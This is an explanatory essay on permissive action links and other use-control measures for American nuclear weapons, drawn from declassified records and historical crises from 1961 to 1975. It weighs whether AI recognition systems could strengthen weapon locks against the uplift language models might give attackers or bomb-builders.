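# Could AI stop unauthorised use of nuclear weapons? Weapon locks, AI authentication and the proliferation debate

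## What use control means and what is asked of AI

Use control is the set of devices and procedures that permit authorised use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay any other use. Its best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock built into the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Guards, staff vetting and rules about who may be alone with a warhead provide much of the remaining protection. Could artificial intelligence (AI) go further, and make a nuclear weapon useless to anyone without authority to use it? AI systems can recognise faces, voices and objects, and a lock or a checkpoint might use that ability. Other AI systems might help an attacker break the lock, or help someone build a bomb without one.

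Governments ask for less than a weapon that is "useless to anyone". The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the newest American order on the subject, defines use control as systems, devices or procedures that ensure timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) also allows for delay, and the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) defines even "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. Officials mostly want a lock to give their forces enough time to get a stolen weapon back, so the 2026 order requires measures that help with recapture and recovery.

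American officials use the term "surety" to cover safety, security and use control. Safety deals with accidents, security with keeping unauthorised people away from the weapon, and use control with what happens if one of them reaches it anyway.

### Always and never

The always/never requirement is that a weapon always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, sets out the American version, in which only the President can give a proper order. In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) calls the requirement a bind because its two halves can directly conflict.

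Every check between an order and an explosion is one more thing that has to work in a crisis, when the person who holds the code may be dead and the radio link gone. Removing a check leaves the wrong person with one fewer obstacle. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, shows this trade-off in how leaders delegate authority. A leader who gives field commanders the power to use nuclear weapons in advance gets a faster response, but with fewer layers of authorisation and a higher chance of unwanted use. Close supervision lowers that chance, but it slows the response, and an enemy might disable the arsenal by striking first at the weapons or the leadership.

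Advance delegation also shows how a lock can defeat its owner's plans. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised American forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers examine what such an arrangement requires in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Delegation is meant for times when nobody can reach the political leadership, so the commander must already hold everything needed to give a valid order. A PAL whose code is kept in Washington would block the response the President had approved. But a commander who holds everything needed can also give an order the President never approved, and it will look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Feaver and Geers add a third demand to the usual two, that civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others. Some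 measures that serve this demand make the first two harder to reconcile.

According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the instructions of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, quantify part of the "always" half of the requirement. They define a probability that crews will receive a valid order and perform every action needed to commit a weapon. Adding another compulsory check to that chain can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. The Department of Energy calls hostile acts aimed at this half of the requirement "denial of authorised use", meaning any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working as intended. A lock that an enemy can jam is therefore a weakness, and so is an AI lock that an enemy can trick into refusing the right person.

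Governments have mostly managed the conflict by changing the balance over time, with the locks at their strongest in peacetime. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* points out that sending codes from the centre is not always feasible in the confusion of war. Designers therefore developed locks that block use of the weapons for a while and then pass control to the people in the field. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, likewise describes PALs as protection during transit and storage, and warns that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a limited nuclear strike.

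### Accidents are a separate problem

A nuclear weapon can also detonate, or come close to it, by accident. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The breakup pulled out a safety pin that a crew member would normally have removed by hand. One bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its power came on, its parachute opened, and it produced a firing signal when it hit the ground. But a single switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) describes Parker Jones's analysis of the crash, a paper headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". Jones supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads.

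That switch offers doubtful reassurance. In an internal film that Wellerstein transcribes, Sandia engineers count some thirty other incidents in which the same kind of switch operated by mistake. The impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts the bomb needed to detonate, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which draws on a declassified Sandia report.

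The danger at Goldsboro was accidental detonation. The switch responded to a 28-volt signal and required no code, so it gave some protection in an accident but none against a crew determined to arm the weapon. A PAL addresses the second danger. Engineers also measure the two kinds of protection differently. Before a weapon has received its enabling and arming signals, the Department of Defense allows a chance of premature nuclear detonation of no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Before the enabling signals, it allows no more than one in a million in any credible accident. Such figures make sense for hazards like fire and lightning, but a person can study the design and adapt. The handbook that gives these limits gives no odds for defeating use control.

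Some precautions help prevent both accidents and unauthorised use. A 1959 Sandia study that the National Security Archive published considered putting the aircraft's arming switch under lock and key, and called for weapons that could resist sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions" as well as honest error. It also acknowledged that as long as the armed forces wanted weapons ready for use, safety was a matter of probability.

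### The people a lock might face

An unauthorised user is anyone who tries to use an existing weapon without a valid order. These users differ greatly in what they already have, and so in how much a better lock could do to stop them.

A thief or terrorist has the weapon and perhaps some tools, but probably little knowledge of the design and little time. The Department of Energy counts the theft of a nuclear explosive as "deliberate unauthorized use" even if nothing detonates.

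An ally that hosts American weapons may have trained crews and aircraft that can carry the bomb, and lack only permission to use it. Under the procedure in the 1996 Department of Defense manual, American custodians hand over the weapons only after valid orders arrive by two routes, one from NATO commanders to the allied unit and one from American commanders to the custodians. A coded lock suits this situation well because host soldiers who overpowered the custodians would have the bomb but not the code needed to use it.

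Insiders are harder to stop. Arceneaux describes an officer who deliberately goes round the chain of command, and another who fires without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. Both are at their proper posts with genuine identity cards, so a system that verifies identity, even by face, would correctly let them through. The main American answer is a procedure that requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each of whom must know the task well enough to notice a wrong move by the other. The 2013 Department of Defense directive also bars people with access to secret data on how someone might bypass the controls from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

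Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and networks that carry warnings to leaders and authenticated orders to nuclear forces. It depends on equipment and software that encode, send and decode those orders. An intruder in a computer network might try to forge an order or block a real one without ever coming near a warhead. Tampering can start years earlier, in a factory, so the 2026 Department of Energy order requires protection against components with malicious content that could override use control, along with checks on whether anyone has corrupted a weapon system or its codes.

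Even perfect locks on every warhead in the world would not stop someone from building their own bomb, because a home-made device has no PAL and no authorised user to impersonate. The obstacles to building one are the shortage of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction) and the skill needed to use it.

### Two kinds of AI, and two kinds of mistake

"AI" in this debate refers to two different things. The first is the recognition system, which accepts or rejects a face, a voice, a message or a radiation measurement. Developers train it on examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in the data. In use, a typical system compares a new input with what it has on file and produces a score, and someone has to choose the score needed for acceptance.

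The second is the language model, the technology behind chatbots. Developers train it mainly on enormous amounts of text, and it answers questions, explains technical subjects and writes computer code. With suitable tools, it can also carry out a long series of steps on a computer by itself. It matters here chiefly because it might help an attacker or a bomb-builder. That danger is usually measured as uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the search engines, books and software they already had.

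Recognition systems can accept the wrong person or reject the right one. Suppose an office door has a face-recognition camera, and that 10 of the 10,000 visits in a month are by strangers and the rest are by staff. The camera admits one of the 10 strangers, a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent. It also turns staff away on about 100 of their 9,990 visits, for example because someone has a new haircut or is wearing a scarf. This is a false rejection rate of about 1 per cent. Of the roughly 109 alarms the security desk receives, 9 are for strangers and about 100, or eleven in twelve, are for staff.

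The camera's alarms are unreliable mainly because strangers are rare. The share of strangers among all visitors is called the base rate. If half the visits were by strangers, the same camera with the same error rates would be right in about 99 per cent of its alarms. Nuclear thieves, forged launch orders and smuggled plutonium are far rarer than strangers at an office door, so an AI system looking for them with the same error rates would produce an even larger share of false alarms.

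If the office manager makes the camera stricter, it keeps out more strangers but also locks out more staff. The same trade-off applies to the always/never requirement for nuclear weapons, because a false acceptance breaks "never" and a false rejection breaks "always". AI is attractive here because a more accurate system can reduce both errors at once, but with any given system somebody still has to choose which error to tolerate.

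### What the two sides claim

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sets out the optimistic case for using AI to control access to nuclear weapons. Controlling access means deciding whom to trust and then admitting only those people. For the first task, the United States already evaluates its nuclear personnel continuously for signs such as debt, drug use or misconduct, and AI could sift this information and flag items for human review. The second task is pattern recognition, at which AI excels, such as comparing a person's walk with a stored record of it. More ambitious versions would have AI check the order, confirm that an object is a real warhead, or detect nuclear material on the move. The most ambitious is a weapon that works only for its rightful users. Recognising people by their face or walk is appealing because these are harder to hand over than a code, which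 works for anyone who steals it.

Lin's own tests for a sensible use of AI favour the modest versions. He considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output and can compare it with known facts, and the rest of the system can work without it. An extra camera at a storage site in peacetime meets these conditions fairly well, while a compulsory AI check on a launch order during an attack does badly on nearly all of them.

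An AI lock would also be hard to reconcile with governments' commitments to human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records such commitments from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Congress wrote into law for 2025 the American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a President's nuclear decisions. The usual fear behind these pledges is that a machine could launch a weapon, but an AI lock could also block a launch. Governments have agreed no guidelines on how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

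The opposing claim is that AI helps attackers more than it improves weapon locks. A model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an intruder, and software similar to voice recognition can imitate a voice. AI could also act as an expert tutor and help someone build a home-made bomb sooner. Better locks protect only the weapons whose owners install them, whereas anyone with access to a capable model can ask it for help. The two claims are compatible, since AI could improve the locks on existing weapons and still leave the world worse off by helping people build their own. The main question is how much it would help them, since they would still need to obtain fissile material such as plutonium.

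Different evidence bears on each claim. Evidence on the hopeful claim includes declassified records of what the locks can do, histories of crises that put them under strain, calculations of the error rates an AI check would need, and laboratory trials of systems that recognise people, warheads or nuclear material. Evidence on the opposing claim includes security tests in which AI attacks codes and networks, exercises from before the AI era in which outsiders tried to design a bomb, and tests of AI models on nuclear questions. Expert surveys and simulations cover the wider effect on proliferation. They deserve less weight because they collect judgements and assumptions, whereas a trial can record a failure.

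Much of the most useful evidence is secret. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) restricts two categories of data. Sigma 14 covers the vulnerability of American weapons to deliberate unauthorised use or to denial of authorised use, and Sigma 15 covers the design and function of use control systems. Only people with specific authorisation and a need to know may discuss either. If a test team has defeated a modern lock, its report would be Sigma 14 data, so the absence of any such report in public is weak evidence that the locks hold. Lin acknowledges that the public also does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

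## How American nuclear weapon locks work, from declassified records

The first American nuclear weapons had no coded locks and little need for them, because civilian agents of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then built the warheads, kept each bomb's fissile core separate from the rest of it. Crews put the two together only when preparing for war, so a soldier who wanted to misuse the bomb would first have had to get the core from the civilians. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how this protection disappeared in the mid-1950s, when new designs sealed the core inside the weapon at the factory. (S2C is shorthand for safety, security and use control, on which Stevens worked for three decades.) The new designs made better use of scarce fissile material, but anyone who had the weapon now also had its core.

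Civilian custody was ending as well. By fiscal year 1961, presidential transfers to the armed forces had left the Commission with less than 10 per cent of the stockpile, according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. Bundy was President Kennedy's national security adviser.

### What the inspectors found in Europe

By 1960 the United States kept complete nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, and allied crews operated some of the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons until hostilities began. Late that year five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, visited more than fifteen weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, accompanied them as scientific adviser.

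In a letter to Kennedy on 15 February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the custody system "fictional" and warned him of the risk of unauthorised use. The members were especially worried about the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey. They also complained that the Department of Defense had not given Congress the information about NATO arrangements that the law required. Their study proposed new ways of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse, and at least two American guards for every weapon in transit.

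*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) describes a scene from the trip that became famous. A German or Turkish aircraft stood on the runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to go, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Agnew later recalled, according to Gizmodo, that the sentry did not know what he would do. Stein and Feaver admit that the details are hazy, and the story seems to rest largely on Agnew, who was still telling it at conferences decades later (Arms Control Wonk, *Greetings from Los Alamos*). The committee's letter is better evidence because it was written within weeks of the trip, and it supports the story's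 main point that American custody of weapons on allied aircraft was mostly nominal.

Kennedy took the warning seriously. He wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and he and Bundy stopped sending more to allies until there were plans to fit locks.

### From a safety switch to a lock

Sandia had already built the device that became the lock, but for a different purpose. Earlier in 1960 two of its engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had briefed Agnew on equipment to prevent accidental detonations. Much of it consisted of sensors that kept a warhead from arming until they detected the motion of flight. These sensors could not work on a demolition charge, which does not fly. For such weapons Sandia could offer a switch, invented by the engineer Don Wilkes, that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical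 pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens describes the series as a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". It only had to be a signal that an accident was unlikely to produce.

After the trip, Agnew saw that the same switch could keep a weapon locked until someone sent the right pulses. He, Cotter and Johnny Foster of the Livermore laboratory began suggesting designs.

Officials spent much of 1961 arguing about whether they wanted locks at all. Three high-level committees, chaired by military officers or defence officials, produced Top Secret studies, some of which concluded that guards and other security measures were enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed in a paper that OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* describes, and distrusted anything that might bypass established arrangements. Stern, the Pentagon research official who chaired one of the committees,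 believed that locks would safeguard custody and control. An official named Pender was less sure, pointing out that a lock could not stop anyone seizing a weapon, although it would probably remove the main motive for doing so. Guards and fences therefore remained necessary, and the lock would limit what a thief or a mutinous unit could gain by getting past them.

Sandia called the device a "prescribed action link" until the armed services insisted on "permissive action link". Stevens considers the change subtle but critical. It reflected the dispute between civilians and the military over who would control the weapons.

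### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in or on its way to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options a week earlier. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which included even the bombs for American carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner estimated that it would cost about $23 million and expected crews to finish installation in August 1964.

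Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- Stopping a single deranged person. Existing safeguards already did part of this, and Wiesner thought the new locks would probably be decisive.
- Meeting the legal and political requirements for American control. Wiesner left this question to others.
- Keeping American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle. He thought the locks would certainly deter this.
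- Making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it by force. Wiesner wrote that nobody could fully achieve this without further research, which would have to produce a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to get round the lock.

Achieving the last aim would come closest to making a weapon useless to anyone without authority. This was not possible in 1962, but Kennedy approved the programme because the easier aims were worth the money. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks.

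Much of the first equipment was improvised. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get Sandia's electromechanical switch, which needed a preset number. Wiesner proposed ordinary mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for some bombs that were hard to refit. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would keep a part needed for arming in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner had no specific equipment for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that posed a particularly difficult problem because it was so small and likely to be so near the front.

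He also had to reassure commanders that a locked weapon would work in a war. The equipment was simple, he wrote, and would not make the weapons less reliable, but they would be inoperable if the code never arrived from headquarters. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency the President could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, restoring the readiness and control that existed before the locks. The lock's protection would therefore depend on who had the code, which leaders could change at any time without altering the hardware.

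### Why the armed forces resisted, and why they gave way

Air Force units with custody of some missiles received the first kits in 1961, only about seven months after funding became available. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over almost everything else. Smith and Cotter carried a demonstration set of about 25 pounds to so many briefings that it became familiar carry-on luggage on the daily flights between Albuquerque and Washington.

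Many officers disliked the locks. Stevens reports a feeling that civilians had forced them on the military and that they were an unnecessary obstacle to missions. Unreliable batteries and chargers in the early control equipment added to the resentment. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to work through the problems with the crews and report back to the designers, which eased some of the anger. Smith and Cotter had already gone to Europe to help officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the President's authority.

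The locks also gave the services some freedom. In a crisis, weapons concentrated at a few well-known bases are an easy target, but scattering them makes them easier to steal or misuse. With locks, commanders could disperse the weapons and hold back the codes. The promise that codes could be sent forward in an emergency must also have made the locks easier to accept. Still, resistance never entirely ended, and Stevens recalls serving and retired officers confronting him about the locks.

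### Six kinds of lock

American engineers developed several generations of lock, and many older locks stayed in service after newer ones were introduced. The letters below are the official PAL categories. Mechanical locks came before these categories and remained in use alongside the lettered PALs for decades.

| Lock | Code | Typical weapons | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Short-range missiles, artillery shells, demolition charges | Blocks access to the weapon or to something needed for arming |
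| Category A | 4 digits | Missiles | Electromechanical switch that crews operate with a portable controller |
| Category B | 4 digits | Bombs | Crews can enter the code from the cockpit, check it, relock the weapon and change the code |
| Category C | 6 digits | Uncertain | Limited number of tries |
| Category D | 6 digits, with several valid codes | Lance missile first, then bombs and shells | Codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
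| Category F | 12 digits | Later weapons | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

Published accounts differ on some of these details. Some give the mechanical locks three digits at first and four later, while others give them five. Most put Category A at four digits, but a few put it at five. Many leave out Category C, which may have been a later version of Category B. Some Category B models also limited the number of tries. The order in which the features appeared is clearer than the exact specification of any one lock.

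Many mechanical locks had a split code. Two people each knew half of it, so neither could open the lock alone. A unit could re-code a lock to replace a leaked code, or to take back control after a crisis in which the codes had gone out to the field.

With Category D, a single message could unlock some weapons but not others. If the President wanted to release twenty of a hundred bombs in Europe, and those twenty shared a code that the others did not accept, headquarters would need to send only that code. Each weapon accepted several codes (six, in one declassified description), so it could belong to several overlapping groups. Some other codes gave a realistic response in exercises without unlocking anything, and others disabled the weapon.

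Group codes also reduce the number of codes that must reach the field in wartime. Leaders must still choose between distributing the codes widely, which makes it easier for an insider to use a weapon without authorisation, and keeping them at a few headquarters that an enemy could destroy.

### The chance of guessing a code

Suppose a lock allows ten tries before it disables the weapon, a hypothetical number because the government does not publish the real limits. Suppose also that the code is random, only one code works, and a thief never repeats a guess. A code of *n* digits has 10ⁿ possible values, so the thief's chance of success is 10 divided by 10ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to try every code on a lock with no limit, at one try every ten seconds.

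| Code length | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries | Time to try them all with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 28 hours |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 116 days |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | About 317,000 years |

With no limit on tries, a patient thief might therefore break a four-digit code in little more than a day, and on average would need only half the time shown. A limit of ten tries would cut the thief's chance to one in a thousand. A machine that could enter a thousand codes a second would try every six-digit code in about 17 minutes, so a limit on tries matters more than two extra digits. With twelve digits, the machine would need about 32 years.

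Features that make a lock more convenient can also make its code easier to guess. If any of six different codes opens a six-digit lock, ten tries succeed about once in 17,000 attempts instead of once in 100,000. Splitting a code between people gives less protection when the code is short. An insider who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only a hundred possibilities left, so ten tries would give him a one in ten chance of opening the lock. If he knew half of a twelve-digit code, he would still have a million possibilities left.

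All these odds also assume that the code isn't an obvious number, and historians still dispute whether American missile crews used a code of eight zeros for many years. The odds don't apply to someone who already has the code.

### Why designers worried more about bypass

Anyone who steals a weapon can try to arm it by bypassing the lock, and a longer code does not stop them. Stein and Feaver write that designers recognised from the start that preventing this was the harder problem.

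Sandia had some of its own engineers try to defeat the locks. The laboratory called this "blackhatting", with the designer as the "whitehat", and it was an early form of what computer security experts now call red-teaming. According to Stevens, Sandia gave a prototype of the first electromechanical switch to the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking organisation, which tried for about two weeks to find the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the inventor's division, was not satisfied, and after some unusual experiments he found a way to obtain the code.

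Sandia had assumed that attackers must be independent of the designers to give an honest verdict, but Stevens suggests that Kane's close knowledge of small switches may have mattered more. The episode also gives anyone judging a lock from outside a reason to be cautious about negative results, since two weeks of failure by expert code-breakers proved little about what a different specialist could do. The same caution should apply to a published test in which AI fails to defeat a lock.

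In mid-1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved development of the more protective systems from Livermore to Sandia, which set up a division to attack them and hired two outside contractors to do the same. Ordinary weapon parts have specifications to meet, but nobody had yet defined which attackers the new locks should resist or how the locks should respond, so the engineers had trouble deciding what counted as success. Stevens doubts that a single probability can express the risk of unauthorised use, because the risk depends on who attacks and with what. Analysts therefore work through particular threats instead.

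### Weapons that disable themselves

Livermore's engineers decided in 1961 not to try to build an indestructible lock. According to Stein and Feaver, they instead worked on a weapon that would become unusable if someone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. A thief who broke through the protection would be left with a weapon that would not detonate. Stevens writes that the development work was complete by mid-1965. Sandia disbanded the design team and shelved the technology until a customer wanted it, and the division that had attacked the designs moved on to uses outside nuclear weapons. Weapons with Category D and F locks later used the approach.

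The Department of Defense handbook describes two systems of this kind. Command disablement must be activated by a person and disables essential components without an explosion. Active protection activates automatically when it senses an attempt to reach critical components, and damages or destroys them. Guards who are about to lose control of a site can use command disablement if they have time. Active protection is for cases where they have already lost the weapon or never noticed the theft.

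Older plans for denying weapons to an enemy were much cruder. In the early 1960s, American troops in Europe prepared to blow up their nuclear weapons with explosive charges, or to burn them as a last resort, if an attacker was about to overrun a storage site. Stevens watched exercises there and was impressed by how efficiently the crews worked, but on reflection he was astonished by the damage that actually destroying so many weapons would do to the surroundings. A commander may well hesitate to give such an order, and would find it easier to order the weapons quietly disabled.

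Self-disabling weapons make the "always" side of the always/never requirement harder to meet. Stein and Feaver say that too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, would disable the later weapons until a weapons plant reassembled them. A mistake by an authorised crew could therefore disable a working weapon when it was needed, and so could a saboteur who couldn't use the weapon but deliberately triggered its defences. The protection must react to a clever thief but not to rough handling or an ordinary repair, and making it more sensitive is likely to cause more false alarms.

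### The strongest claim for the locks

For weapons with the later locks, Stein and Feaver report a belief that someone could have the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory, and still be unable to cause a detonation without the code. If that is right, these weapons come close to the fourth aim on Wiesner's list.

Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. Stein and Feaver report what people believed in 1987, not the results of a named test, and the records that could support or contradict that belief are secret because they cover vulnerabilities and use control designs. Officials have generally claimed less. Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress in 1976 that the locks reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation, and the 1996 Department of Defense manual says only that they delay deliberate unauthorised acts. These statements also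 cover older locks, so they do not disprove the claim, but Kane's success shows why designers' confidence cannot replace the test record.

Even if the claim is true, it never applied to the whole arsenal. Stein and Feaver themselves report that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's order, and other gaps lasted for years. The claim also covers only detonating the weapon as built. A disabled warhead still contains fissile material, so the guards would have to recover it however well the lock had worked.

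### Sensors that wait for a real flight

Another barrier keeps the weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of its intended delivery, often using accelerometers, which measure changes in motion. The Department of Defense calls the modern version a trajectory-sensing subsystem. A missile warhead, for example, climbs out of the atmosphere and comes back down in a predictable way, which someone who stole only the warhead could not easily reproduce.

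These sensors were originally meant to protect against accidents. Between 1959 and 1961 Sandia fitted them to warheads bound for Europe, and its staff called them "goofproofers". The name offended the people whose mistakes the sensors were meant to prevent, and one manager was told that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. The main model required such precise machining that Stevens links it to the invention of the clean room, the dust-free workshop now used to make computer chips.

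Environmental sensors offer much less protection against an ally or a crew that already has the right aircraft or missile. A pilot on the runway in Germany could have given the bomb the flight conditions its sensors required, so a code was still necessary.

Modern warheads also contain a device that resembles a coded lock but serves mainly to prevent accidents. The handbook describes switches called "stronglinks", each of which responds only to a specific pattern of electrical pulses. A person must enter one of these patterns. The designers chose patterns that lightning or static electricity would be extremely unlikely to produce. A PAL code must also be secret, because it guards against people, who could learn it.

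Sandia insisted on keeping safety features separate from use control because the two need to operate at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, preferably after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, while a use control switch should close soon after a valid order so that the weapon is ready in time. The F-4 aircraft on alert for NATO showed how the two could interfere with each other. They were too old to send a new bomb its safety signal in flight, and the Air Force chose to keep the bombs on alert with one of their two safety features already out of use. Stevens argued that the loading crew should instead send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood would happen as late as practicable. The 1996 manual calls safety and use control "inseparable" in the sense that officials must judge how a use control design affects safety, which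 is compatible with keeping the hardware separate.

### Coded switches on aircraft and missiles

Many long-range American weapons rely on a lock in the aircraft or missile system rather than in the warhead. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963), the Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for the new land-based missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Bombers and land-based missiles had coded controls by about 1977, as officials became more concerned about insiders. The Navy added them to missile submarines later.

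Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers now all depend on a code from outside. The missile and submarine crews need a code to launch, and bomber crews need one to complete a step that comes before arming. The code arrives with an emergency action message, the coded order that reaches the forces once the President has authorised use. The 1996 manual calls the system for land-based missiles the Positive Enable System, and the one for bombs and cruise missiles the Code Enable System. It also describes a simpler precaution, which is to remove a critical component and store it securely elsewhere until the order comes.

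A crew uses authentication to check that an order comes from the President, while an enabling code makes the equipment work. The codes that accompany the President identify the President and do not unlock any weapon. An intruder who forged a convincing order but lacked the enabling code would still face the lock. If the crew already held the code, only its training and procedures would stop it from acting on the forged order.

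### The locks in current official descriptions

According to the 2020 handbook, most modern American PAL systems have a switch that accepts multiple codes, so the principle behind Category D has become standard. Some of the lock's equipment, such as portable controllers and cables, can be outside the weapon and also needs protection.

Control now begins before the military receives the weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and produces American warheads, puts use control features into effect as early as practical during assembly and removes them as late as practical during disassembly. The agency also researches new use control methods and helps other departments plan for the recovery of lost or stolen weapons.

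The handbook states that some weapon types lack command disablement and some lack active protection, but not which types. Outsiders can therefore describe in some detail the protections available to American designers, but cannot tell which of them a particular bomb has.

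## Cases that tested the locks, and practice in other countries

No public record shows an unauthorised user trying to open a PAL and failing. In the known cases, owners feared losing control of their weapons, which usually had no working coded lock. These cases reveal more about guards, emergency orders and luck than about how well locks work, but they also reveal much about why governments left locks off.

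### The Jupiter missiles in Turkey, 1962

By October 1962 Turkey had fifteen Jupiters, nuclear-armed missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from there. Turkish forces held the missiles, while American custodians held the warheads. In a 1959 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, State Department planner Henry Owen had argued against the deployment, which he thought would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war by firing "in haste or error". In 1961 the State Department asked for assurance that the Turks could not use the missiles alone, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the Pentagon was applying "the best feasible methods of control". These probably included a two-key system, which required an American and a Turkish officer to act together. Some weapons in Europe had PALs by the time of the Cuban crisis, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not.

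Kennedy worried that if the Soviet Union attacked the Jupiters, someone at the bases might fire back without asking him. At a White House meeting that he was secretly taping, he pressed Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, to repeat the existing orders. According to History News Network, Nitze gave in, and within an hour the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the NATO commander an urgent message ordering that nobody fire a Jupiter without the President's specific authorisation. The American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them".

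Kennedy was therefore relying on a small number of soldiers to wreck their own side's weapons, possibly while under attack. No attack came, so nobody learned whether they would have done it. The evidence is unusually good because both the order and a tape of the exchange survive. Nitze left the exchange out of his memoirs, and without the tape historians would not know that the President doubted the earlier instructions were enough.

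### Greece and Turkey, 1974

On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens engineered a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American nuclear weapons, were now close to war with each other. Thomas Reed, who became Secretary of the Air Force in 1976, described the episode in a memoir nearly thirty years later. He wrote that during a fight between two NATO allies, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons had no PALs and that some of the allies' commanders wanted those weapons. Reed did not name the two countries, but given the year, he almost certainly meant Greece and Turkey.

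Official records support the outline of the story but do not confirm the detail about the locks. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes an order that Schlesinger gave when Turkish troops landed. It concerned aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, but censors have blacked out what he wanted done. The remaining words fit an order to take nuclear weapons off the aircraft and missiles, and Greece did have surface-to-air missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but this reading is an inference. The history also mentions reports that the Turks were not fully cooperating with the American efforts. Greece had just seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them bound for Turkey, so the fear that a host government might take American weapons was plausible.

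Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, assured his British counterpart that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". The worry returned a year later, when Turkey was closing American installations because Congress had cut off its military aid. In an August 1975 White House conversation, published by the National Security Archive, General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently the places where the weapons were stored. An American officer who lost outside contact could decide to open fire, and Brown wanted to restrict that to an obvious raid. Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons. Brown also thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly, and they made no move against the weapons.

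In 1974 and 1975, then, the weapons' main protection was guards, removal plans and the host countries' restraint. According to Reed, the Pentagon finished installing PALs two years after the crisis. That can only be true if "PAL" includes the mechanical combination locks that many of the weapons still had in 1981.

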